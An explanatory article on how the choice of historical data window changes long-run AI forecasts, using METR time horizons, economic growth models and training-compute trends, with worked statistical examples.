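# How the choice of historical window shapes long-run AI forecasts

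## What does a long-run AI forecast take from history?

A long-run AI forecast estimates how capable AI systems will become over the coming years or decades, or how they will affect economic growth. Forecasters ask, for example, when AI will match human experts at most kinds of work, how much computing power developers will use to train the largest systems, and whether the world economy will start to grow much faster. Nobody has seen human-level AI arrive before, so forecasters work from records of computing power, test results, economic output, and the histories of earlier technologies. They have to choose how much of each record to use, and a different choice often changes the forecast.

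### A trend, a law or a set of precedents

Forecasters borrow a trend to extend, a law of growth to fit, or a set of precedents to count.

Extending a trend is the simplest of these. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, scores them by "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a system is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, used this measure to predict the coming year. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the best system then had a horizon of about five hours, and that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Two doublings would give 20 hours, so the trend pointed to somewhat less than that by the end of 2026.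 This method assumes that whatever drove the growth will continue at the same rate, but it doesn't require an explanation of why horizons grow.

A law of growth is an equation that relates how fast something grows to another quantity, often its current size. The forecaster estimates the equation's constants from past data and then runs it forward, and the forecast can include a change of pace that has not yet appeared in the data. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted such a law to twelve thousand years of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. Under the fitted law, output becomes infinite around 2047, which Roodman takes as a sign of instability rather than a literal prediction.

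Counting precedents means asking how often something has happened in cases like the present one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, described one such method in a January 2023 review of forecasts. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" treat AI research since 1956, when the field began, as a run of failed attempts to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, and use those failures to estimate the chance that the next attempt succeeds. The method starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures and no successes. After ten failures the chance is 1 in 12, and after 64 it is 1 in 66. Before any failures the rule gives one half, which is absurdly high for the first year of AI research, so Davidson used lower starting values. The forecaster must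 also decide what counts as a trial, because a calendar year, a month and a year of one researcher's work give very different counts of failures for the same stretch of history.

### The four choices in a historical window

The historical window is the part of the past that a forecast rests on. Four choices fix it.

- The start date. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the time METR's horizons take to double at about 210 days over the longer record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.
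- The end date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues projected an infinite world population in 2026, from a series that stopped eight years before population growth peaked, as Roodman notes.
- The spacing of observations. The first two figures in Roodman's output series are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart.
- The series or cases. OpenAI researchers who looked at about 15 AI systems found training compute doubling every 3.4 months, while Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) covers more than 120 systems and gives about six months.

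Studies seldom differ in only one choice. The two compute studies cover different systems and end in different years, so the gap between 3.4 and six months is not due only to the added systems.

Forecasters must choose an end date for their data. Most use the present, but the newest observations are often the least reliable. METR warns that its present tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, which is where the strongest systems now fall, so a forecaster has to decide whether to include those measurements. Ending the data early also allows a hindcast, which fits a model only to data before some past date and compares its forecast with what followed.

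The spacing of observations matters because an ordinary curve fit weights each one equally. If a series has two figures for five millennia and a dozen for the last two centuries, the recent centuries will largely determine the shape of the curve, whether or not the forecaster intended it. The choice of cases can also affect the trend, even when the dates stay the same. When METR (2026) released a new version of its test with more long tasks, it reported that the trend was "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

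### Logarithmic scales and doubling times

Most quantities in these forecasts grow by multiplication. On an ordinary chart, such a quantity stays near zero for years and then shoots up, which makes the chart hard to read. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal multiples, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Growth at a constant percentage rate then appears as a straight line, which is steeper when growth is faster.

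The usual measure of steepness is the doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double. A quantity with a doubling time of d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) each year.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5x | about 1,500x |
| 3.6 months | 10x | about 1,000x |
| 5.7 months | 4.3x | about 80x |
| 7 months | 3.3x | about 35x |

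The same formula works in days, with 365 in place of 12. Greenblatt's doubling time of 210 days means growth of about 3.3x a year, and the 135-day doubling time means about 6.5x. This change often causes confusion because it is correct to say both that doublings came a little over 50% more often and that the yearly growth factor roughly doubled. For slow growth, it is easier to convert percentages to years. An economy growing 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and one growing 30% a year doubles in about two years and eight months.

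Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, so a claim that AI is "improving exponentially" is a claim about some particular measure. Time horizons are an example. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on a logarithmic chart. A forecaster whose window includes the years when horizons crossed the easier stretch may treat the quick progress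 there as evidence about the harder stretch ahead.

### Steady growth and accelerating growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. A savings account at 1% interest grows exponentially, even though "exponential" just means fast in everyday speech. Superexponential growth is growth whose percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Hyperbolic growth, one kind of superexponential growth, reaches infinity at a finite date.

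The table shows two quantities that start at 1 and double in the first ten years. The steady one keeps doubling every ten years. Each doubling of the accelerating one takes half as long as the last, because its growth rate is proportional to its size.

| Level reached | Year, steady growth | Year, accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 |
| 8 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 16 | 40 | 18.75 |
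| 1,024 | 100 | 19.98 |

If a quantity takes 10 years to double and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, it becomes infinite at year 20, because 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on adds up to 20. Real quantities do not become infinite, so a curve of this kind must stop fitting before then, though it may describe the earlier years quite well. Not all superexponential growth becomes infinite at a fixed date. If the growth rate rises by one percentage point every year, growth keeps accelerating but the quantity is always finite.

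Data from only year 0 and year 10 cannot distinguish the two columns, because both curves pass through both points. By year 20, one gives 4 and the other gives infinity. More observations help if they fall where the curves differ. METR fits an exponential to its time horizons because, for systems released between early 2019 and March 2025, it matched the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR also rejected the logistic curve, an S-shape that begins like an exponential and then levels off, because the record showed no levelling and because, with only the lower part of an S to fit, tiny differences in the data lead to very different ceilings. That is a sound reason for leaving a ceiling out of the fit, but it is not evidence that no ceiling exists.

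### Inside and outside views

Psychologists distinguish between an inside view and an outside view. Forecasters who take the inside view work from the details of the case at hand, such as the plan, the steps and the obstacles. With the outside view, they set those details aside and look up what happened in similar cases. These cases form a reference class, and how often an outcome occurs among them is its base rate. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, and that this makes their forecasts too optimistic.

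The textbook chapter *The outside view* retells Daniel Kahneman's example of his team writing a school curriculum and textbook. The members guessed that a draft would take between one and a half and two and a half years, but it took eight. One of them knew at the time that some comparable teams had given up and the rest had needed seven to ten years.

The lesson applies only partly to AI. A curriculum team can compare itself with other curriculum teams, but an AI forecaster has to decide what to compare AI with, and different choices give different base rates. Davidson's count treats AI as a hard research goal that people have pursued since 1956. Another model in Epoch AI's review builds on work by the economist Robin Hanson. It treats AI as the next in a short series of jumps to a faster mode of economic production, and counts how many times the economy doubled between jumps.

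In that review, inside-view and outside-view forecasts gave very different dates. Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which Epoch AI classed as an inside view, uses comparisons with the brain and with evolution to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a human-level system, and then estimates when developers could afford it. It gave transformative AI a 47% chance of arriving by 2050, while Davidson's priors gave 11%. These are 2023 figures, and some prominent forecasts have since moved decades closer. The inside view has a historical window too, since Cotra's model depends on past trends in hardware prices, algorithms and spending. According to the entry on the terms at LessWrong, a forum where much AI forecasting appears, people now use "outside view" not only for reference classes but also for trend extension and even for a general suspicion of strange conclusions. Because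 the term has become so broad, it is safer to check which past cases a forecaster counted than to rely on the label.

### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI progress or economic growth speeds up sharply because AI does the work that drives it. Forecasters often set a numerical threshold for economic takeoff. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* explains that Cotra's draft report on AI timelines defines transformative AI as AI that makes GWP grow by 20 to 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses a stricter test, which requires GWP in some year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound from a war or a crash does not count.

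*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to American output over ten years with other writers' case for world growth above 30% a year. Much of the gap depends on whether growth stays steady or reinforces itself. If the pace is constant, a forecaster can estimate the time to reach a given level by dividing the remaining distance by the current speed, but if the pace is rising, the forecaster must also estimate how quickly it rises, and a short record gives little information about that.

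In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used both calculations to estimate when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers without AI. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gave July or September 2027. They also used a fuller model, which lets automation speed up further progress. Once they had matched it to the acceleration they inferred for November 2026, it gave a median of February 2027. Part of the difference comes from the fuller model's higher estimate of how skilled AI already is. Both dates depend heavily on what happened in the last few months.

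### Three charges that people run together

A reader who learns that a forecast changes with its historical window may suspect the forecaster of cheating. That suspicion covers three separate charges, which need different evidence.

Anyone with the data can check whether a result depends on its window by refitting the model from other start dates. A good forecast may even need to depend on its window. If the process behind a series changed at some date, which statisticians call a structural break, then earlier data are a misleading guide to later data, and leaving them out should change the answer.

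A critic can fault the reasons for a window without suggesting bad faith. Roodman, for example, starts in 10,000 BCE rather than a million years earlier because the older figures are especially conjectural and because human society took on its modern character with language, 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. Both are good reasons not to start a million years back, but neither is a reason to choose 10,000 BCE over, say, 40,000 BCE.

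Accusing a forecaster of cherry-picking means claiming that they chose the historical window because of the conclusion it gave and did not say so. The chart alone cannot prove this, because two people can publish the same line from the same start date when one fixed the date beforehand and the other tried ten dates and kept the most striking. Telling them apart requires knowing what else each forecaster tried, or finding that one gave a reason for the window and dropped it when it became inconvenient.

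Cotra's forecast of AI's software time horizon for 2026 depended on the choice of historical window. The long trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra saw that recent doublings might be quicker, was unsure which pace to use, and raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Seven weeks later, Cotra was already calling the software forecasts much too conservative, because METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a model released only two and a half months after the one with a five-hour horizon. METR's estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Although the forecast looked too low within two months, Cotra had published the doubt about the window along with the number.

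## Why does moving the start date move the forecast?

A forecaster extends a trend using a growth rate estimated from the observations inside the historical window. Moving the start date adds or drops observations, which can change the estimated rate and therefore the forecast. Moving it would have no effect if the quantity had grown at a constant rate and been measured without error. But the growth rate may have changed, either suddenly or a little every year. A few unusual readings may also fall near the ends of the window, or the series may cover different things in different years.

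The table has an invented ten-year series for each of these cases. Growth is in doublings a year, so 1.0 means the quantity doubled each year and 2.0 means it quadrupled. A forecaster at year 10 draws a straight line from the start year to the latest reading and takes its slope.

| Invented series | Slope from year 0 | Slope from year 5 | Slope from year 7 | True growth, years 10 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
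| Sudden break | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Gradual curve | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| One bad reading | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.33 | 1.0 |
| Changed contents | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

### A break averaged into one slope

The series with a sudden break doubles once a year for five years and twice a year after that. A line fitted from year 0 has a slope of 1.5 doublings a year, though the series never grew at that rate. It predicts a 181-fold rise over the next five years, but the true rise is 1,024-fold. Any start date from year 5 onward gives the right answer. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) works through the same problem with 500 observations and a break in the middle. The full window gives an average halfway between the old level and the new one.

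The cost of sequencing DNA had a break like this. NHGRI, the American genome research institute, dates it to January 2008, when its sequencing centres replaced the older Sanger method with "second generation" machines. The cost then began to fall much faster than Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A window that starts in 2001 therefore mixes the costs of two different methods.

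Changing the start date does not help if the trend breaks at the very end of the window. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places results from many AI tests on a common scale, found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed. That date was chosen as a hard case because AI companies were then starting to introduce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

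### A curve fitted with a straight line

The curved series has doubled n²/10 times by year n, which is 2.5 times by year 5 and 10 times by year 10. Its growth speeds up a little every year, so a later start date gives a steeper line. Every line is still too shallow, because growth keeps speeding up after year 10. With a sudden break, the slope stops changing once the start date has passed the break. With the curved series, the slope keeps changing as the start date moves later, and no year stands out as the right place to start.

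A short window often contains too little information to show which curve to fit. *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011) fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic-type curve to the same carbon dioxide record. The two fits were almost indistinguishable for 1850 to 1954, and again for 1959 to 2009. Yet the date at which the hyperbolic-type curve reaches infinity was 2304 when fitted to the earlier window and 2132 when fitted to the later one. Both windows are at least 50 years long, and the record is much smoother than most records of AI progress.

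METR fit its exponential for time horizons to far less data. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it had only 12 frontier systems, and it judged that a curve with more parameters would probably fit the noise in those 12 points and forecast worse. But if the true path curves on a log scale, the slope of the fitted straight line will depend on the start date.

### Odd readings near the ends

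In the series with one bad reading, the quantity doubles every year, but the last measurement is twice the true value. That error adds 1/10 of a doubling per year to the slope of a ten-year line and 1/3 to the slope of a three-year line. It also raises the level from which the forecast starts. By year 15, the forecast is 2.8 times the true value with the ten-year window and 6.3 times with the three-year window.

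The position of the bad reading matters as much as its size. If the error falls in year 5 instead, a line from year 0 to year 10 is unaffected, but a line starting in year 5 has a slope of 0.8. A least-squares fit, the usual way to draw a trend line, reduces the effect of the error because it uses all the points. If the bad reading is at year 10 again, it raises the fitted slope by about 0.05 over the ten-year window and 0.3 over the three-year window. Points near the ends still have the most influence on the fitted line, and in a short window nearly every point is near an end.

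### A change in what the series contains

Suppose the last series tracks the largest computer on a public register. Through year 5, only universities report their machines. From year 6, companies report too, and their machines are eight times as large. Both groups' machines double in size every year, so growth has not sped up. But a line from year 0 has a slope of 1.3 doublings per year, and a line from year 5 has a slope of 1.6. Any line starting in year 6 or later has the correct slope of 1.0.

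On a chart, a jump caused by a change in how data were collected or compiled looks exactly like real growth, and a forecaster can tell the two apart only by reading the notes on how the series was built. The Scottish Government's *Guide to basic quality assurance in statistics* asks statisticians to investigate every such jump. It lists possible causes including new sampling methods, a different sample size, reworded survey questions, a new survey contractor and errors in collating the data.

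### How much a short window costs

A long window limits the effect of bad readings but is more likely to include a break in the trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how much a short window adds to forecast error. They model the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The typical size of a shock, its standard deviation, is s. Shocks do not fade, so if a technology becomes unusually cheap one year, next year's change starts from the lower cost.

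The forecaster estimates the drift as the average yearly change over the last m steps. This equals the latest value minus the value m steps earlier, divided by m. The values in between cancel out, so the estimate depends only on the first and last points.

A forecast t steps ahead can then go wrong for two reasons:

- New shocks will arrive. Each has a variance of s², and t of them add up to s²t.
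- The estimated drift is off, because it includes the average of m past shocks. That average has a variance of s²/m. The forecast repeats the mistake at each of t steps, which multiplies its variance by t² and gives s²t²/m.

The total error variance is s²(t + t²/m). The table gives it in units of s².

| Steps ahead (t) | Window of 5 steps | Window of 20 steps | Window of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
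| 1 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 30 | 15 | 11 |
| 20 | 100 | 40 | 24 |

The length of the window hardly matters for a forecast one step ahead. For a forecast ten steps ahead, going from 5 to 20 steps of history halves the variance, but going from 20 to 100 reduces it by only about another quarter. More history can't bring the variance below 10 times that of a single step's shock, because the future shocks remain. When the forecast horizon equals the length of the window, future shocks and error in the estimated trend contribute equally to the variance.

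For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimated s at 0.15 a year. A typical error (one standard deviation) on a ten-year forecast is then a factor of about 2.3 in either direction with a five-year window, and about 1.6 with a hundred-year window. Short windows do even worse because the forecaster also has to estimate s from the data. When Farmer and Lafond divide errors by the estimated s, the expected squared error rises by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for a window of five steps and 1.02 for a window of 100.

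To test the formula, they collected cost records for 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy, household appliances and food. Most of the records came from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. The test used only the 53 technologies whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each one, they ran hindcasts from every possible past year, estimating the drift from the previous five changes and forecasting every later year on record. This gave 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead.

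Errors grew with the forecast horizon almost exactly as t + t²/m predicts, but they were about twice as large as the simple formula implies. The simple random walk leaves out the tendency of good years to follow good years and bad years to follow bad ones. Farmer and Lafond added one parameter for this, the same for all technologies, and chose its value to match the errors. The errors also shrank as the window grew from 4 steps to 16, the longest that at least about a third of the technologies could support. Longer windows would not have helped if large breaks in the drift had been common. Farmer and Lafond conclude that the breaks in the data are not large or frequent enough to prevent useful forecasts.

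Several features of the study limit how widely the finding applies. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies after seeing the full record, so the test leaves out cases like nuclear power, whose costs rose. Some of the products also changed over time. Television sets, for example, were much better at the end of the record than at the start. Sixteen years is also a short period. Farmer and Lafond note that computers improved superexponentially over longer periods, so Moore's law may be a fair approximation only for spans of 50 years or less.

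Other tests have had mixed results. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on the calendar with forecasts based on cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. In the vast majority of cases both erred in the same direction and by a similar amount, so replacing the calendar with production doesn't avoid the problem. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts for more than 11 years ahead were slightly too optimistic about how fast costs would fall. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of such methods, describes a later comparison on six energy technologies in which every method's forecasts were too pessimistic.

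### How much old data cost

If the drift changed at some date, a window that starts earlier includes steps from the old regime. Suppose the drift changed by D, b steps ago. A window of m steps, with m > b, then contains m − b old steps, so the estimated drift is wrong by D(m − b)/m on average. Pesaran and Pick (2010) derive this bias for a one-step-ahead forecast in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*. Forecasting t steps ahead multiplies the bias by t, which adds (tD(m − b)/m)² to the expected squared error.

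The next table shows the sum of the two errors for a forecast five steps ahead, with s = 0.2 and a break five steps ago. The last column gives the sum for a break half as large.

| Window (m) | Noise | Squared bias, D = 0.2 | Total, D = 0.2 | Total, D = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.533 | 0 | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| 5 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 6 | 0.367 | 0.028 | 0.394 | 0.374 |
| 10 | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.550 | 0.363 |
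| 20 | 0.250 | 0.563 | 0.813 | 0.391 |

With the larger break, the best window covers six steps, one of them from before the break. It is barely better than a five-step window, and by ten steps the bias outweighs the gain. With the smaller break, even a 20-step window, with 15 steps from before the break, slightly outperforms one that starts at the break.

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, proved that keeping some data from before a break can reduce the expected squared error, because a few old observations add little bias while making the estimate less variable. The standard advice had been to discard all data from before the break.

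A short calculation shows why. Let a be the share of the window that comes from before the break. The noise in the estimated drift contributes t²s²(1 − a)/b to the error, and this falls in proportion to a. The squared bias is t²D²a², which is close to zero when a is small. The first bit of old data therefore reduces noise by more than it adds bias. The sum is smallest when

a = s²/(2bD²).

For D = 0.2 in the example, a is 0.1, or about half a step of old data. For D = 0.1, a is 0.4, or a little over three steps. If the formula gives 1 or more, the forecaster should use the whole record. Old data are more useful when the break is small or recent, or when the series is noisy. Pesaran and Timmermann add that old data are also more useful if the series was less noisy before the break than after it. The horizon t cancels out of the formula. A longer forecast increases the error from a badly chosen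 window, but in this model it does not change which window is best.

Using the formula requires knowing when the break happened and how large it was. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated series of 100 and 200 observations 5,000 times for each setting. In one setting, the break came after observation 75 of 100 and sharply reduced how strongly each value depended on the one before. A forecaster who knew the break date and used only the last 25 observations had 41% of the squared error of a forecaster who used all 100. In another setting, only the size of the noise changed, and it rose fourfold. Discarding the first 75 observations then increased the squared error by 17%.

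The results were less clear when the forecaster had to estimate the date of the break. In two settings with large breaks at observation 75, the estimated date averaged 62. The method that estimated the best share of old data generally did slightly worse than starting at the estimated break, because it relied on estimates of the break's date and size that contained errors. There is a sound theoretical reason to start a little before a suspected break, but a forecaster is unlikely to find the best start date exactly.

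Ignoring a small structural break often gives a better forecast than starting the data after it. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, designed a test of whether starting after a break would improve the forecast, whereas standard tests only detect whether a break exists. In a large set of macroeconomic and financial series, they found two to three times fewer breaks that mattered for forecasting than a standard test would suggest.

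Forecasters can also average the forecasts from many windows instead of choosing one. Pesaran and Pick do this, and the average always has a smaller bias than the forecast from the longest window alone. In their worked example with 100 observations, averaging did slightly worse when there was no break. When the break was as large as the noise, averaging reduced the squared error by about a third of the noise variance in many cases. On weekly returns for 20 stock index futures, averaging had the smallest errors overall, though many of the differences were not statistically significant.

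*High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) calls the choice of window a difficult problem for which "no fully satisfactory procedure seems to be available". It gives the financial crisis as a case where short windows did harm, because the recent data that forecasters used did not reflect the turbulence of earlier periods. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (Djogbenou, 2026) still follows Pesaran and Timmermann in looking for the window with the smallest expected squared error.

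### How the horizon magnifies the choice

Suppose one start date gives growth of 3.3x a year and another gives 5.3x. After one year the two forecasts differ by a factor of 1.6, which could easily be mistaken for measurement error, but the gap grows by that same factor every year.

| Years ahead | At 3.3x a year | At 5.3x a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 36 | 149 | 4.1 |
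| 6 | about 1,300 | about 22,000 | 17 |
| 10 | about 150,000 | about 17 million | 114 |

A gap of this size is realistic for AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for leading models since 2010 at roughly fourfold to sixfold a year. After six years, growth at the high end of that range produces about 11 times as much compute as growth at the low end.

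The same disagreement looks much smaller as a difference in dates. Growth of 3.3x a year and 5.3x a year gives forecasts 17-fold apart after six years, but the slower path reaches 1,000 times today's level in 5.8 years and the faster one in 4.1. At constant growth rates, the slower path takes 40% longer to reach any target.

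## How fast has AI training compute grown, and since when?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system that helped make neural networks popular, took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI's list of notable models. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, a billion times as much. Researchers who fitted trends to overlapping parts of this record have put the doubling time at 3.4 months, about six months and more than two years.

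Developers often don't publish how much compute they used for training, so others have to estimate it. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez described two ways to do this in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis from May 2018. One is to count the operations for a single training example and multiply by the number of examples. The other is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the time they ran, and the share of that speed they probably reached, usually a third. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI defines one petaflop/s-day as about 10^20 operations.

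Training compute is harder to estimate for recent systems. Epoch AI's *Estimation* sorts its figures into three classes, with 90% intervals that extend a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. OpenAI's GPT-4, one of the most important points in recent trends, is in the class with the widest intervals because its estimate relies on secondhand reports of its training time.

### The 3.4-month trend

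Amodei and Hernandez chose 15 well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate it. The series starts with AlexNet in September 2012 and ends with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two game-playing systems that DeepMind published in October and December 2017. Training compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, which is about 18 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given about a sixfold rise.

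The choice of cases had a large effect on the estimated growth rate. OpenAI listed several important results that had used little compute and left them out of the trend. One was the Transformer, the June 2017 design behind today's language models, which took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train, only about 16 times as much as AlexNet. A line from AlexNet to the Transformer has a doubling time of 14 months. Leaving it out was reasonable because OpenAI was asking how large the largest runs had become, but many readers took the result as the growth rate of AI training in general.

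A later addendum, using data from 1959 onward, reported a doubling time of about two years up to 2012. OpenAI wrote that past trends can't show how long the growth will last, and that it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop in the short term.

Growth slowed almost at once. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in May 2020, was the most compute-intensive model of that year. Alex Lyzhov, who added seven newer systems to OpenAI's data in 2021, found that GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have taken about 600 times as much. Lyzhov concluded that the doubling time from 2018 to 2020 was more than two years.

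### The same dates in a larger sample

In a 2022 Epoch AI paper, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 "milestone" systems going back to 1952 and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute over several time periods.

| Window | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2009 | 19 | 21.3 months | 16.2 to 31.3 |
| 2010 to 2022 | 98 | 5.6 months | 5.0 to 6.2 |
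| 2012 to 2022 | 91 | 5.7 months | 4.9 to 6.7 |
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months | 2.8 to 6.2 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months | 3.3 to 7.1 |

There is good evidence of a structural break around 2010, when growth in training compute rose from about 1.5x a year to more than 4x. Moving the start of the later window from 2010 to 2012 changes the doubling time by only a tenth of a month. Epoch AI also had a reason to choose 2010 apart from the compute data, because by then researchers were already training large models on graphics chips and deep neural networks were producing competitive results.

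The fourth row uses OpenAI's dates but twice as many systems, and it nearly reproduces OpenAI's result. So the gap between the 3.4-month and 5.7-month doubling times comes mostly from the window. Epoch AI warned that many analyses built on the faster figure had overstated the pace by about a factor of two.

In the last three rows, the ten-year window gives slower growth than either of its parts because the lines for the two parts do not join up. The line for 2012 to 2017 ends at about 10^21 FLOP, and the line that starts in December 2017 begins at about 5 × 10^19, some 20 times lower. A single line through the whole decade is flatter because it includes that drop.

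Epoch AI gave two interpretations of these results. In the first, a single trend slowed after 2017. In the second, a new group of very large models split off from the main trend in late 2015, when big companies began spending far more on a few projects, and OpenAI had mixed the two groups. Without the large models, the doubling time is 4.5 months over OpenAI's dates and 4.2 months from December 2017, so growth in training compute for ordinary models did not slow.

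Epoch AI preferred the two-group reading because a single trend had failed to predict what happened after 2017 and because the large models reflected a sharp change in funding. The evidence for it was thin, though. The intervals for the 3.7-month and 4.5-month doubling times overlap so much that the slowdown in the single trend could be noise. Splitting the data also doesn't remove the slowdown, since the large models' training compute went from doubling every 3.0 months to every 8.7 months. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that they had chosen the large models by eye and then set a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. Other thresholds made little difference, but they were still "not confident" in the distinction.

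### What the AlphaGo systems do to a trend line

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing many games against themselves, and most of their compute went into simulating those games. Epoch AI's 2022 paper cites a rough cost of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, against $4.6 million for GPT-3 almost three years later. AlphaGo Zero made growth look fast in OpenAI's window because it was near the end, where a single point affects the slope most. In any window that starts around 2016, both systems are near the beginning and make growth look slow.

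In the 2022 paper, the training compute of 16 large models from September 2015 onward doubled every 9.9 months, and the fitted line reached about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in early 2022. Extending the line gives about 2 × 10^24 FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which used an estimated 2 × 10^25. For July 2025 it gives 1.4 × 10^25, and Grok 4 used 35 times that. Some of the gap exists because the line runs through the middle of the group, so the largest model of any year should be above it, but most of it comes from the slope being too shallow. Epoch AI had suspected that the slope was too shallow, and suggested that the apparent slowdown might be noise or a result of the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022.

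The AlphaGo systems also affect which other models count when a forecaster looks only at models that broke the record for training compute. With AlphaGo Zero included, there are seven record-setters from 2016 to 2022, because few later models exceeded its compute. Removing the two AlphaGo systems raises the number to nine and, in the paper's table, shortens the doubling time from 8.5 months to 7.5, although the paper's text gives the first figure as about a year.

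The size of the outlier is in doubt. Epoch AI's 2022 and 2024 analyses put AlphaGo Zero's training compute at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Its newer list of models gives 6.5 × 10^20, nearly 500 times less, with no explanation for the change. The figures may differ because only one counts the simulated games. With the lower figure, a line from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero has a doubling time of 5.8 months instead of 3.4.

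The largest system before 2018 on the newer list is Google's 2016 translation system, at 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP. On a line from AlexNet to that system, compute doubles every 3.5 months. OpenAI's estimate for the translation system is similar, but it includes a 32-fold allowance for the extra data behind the production version, which is little more than a guess. No later system on the newer list used twice as much compute as the translation system until September 2019. The newer list therefore also shows very fast growth followed by a pause, but the fast growth ends in 2016.

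### Growth by window and by sample

In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 compute estimates for models released since 2010, up from 98. "Notable" models have a highly cited paper, a record result, historical importance or wide use. "Frontier" models were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out.

| Sample | Window (to May 2024) | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
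|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | from 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x | 5.9 months |
| Notable models | from February 2022 | 4.4x | 1.5x to 11.8x | 5.6 months |
| Frontier models | from 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x | 5.0 months |
| Frontier models, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | from 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x | 5.8 months |
| Frontier models, with AlphaGo Master and Zero | from 2018 | 3.3x | 2.8x to 4.1x | 7.0 months |
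| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x | 3.7 months |
| Ten largest language models | from mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x | 5.2 months |

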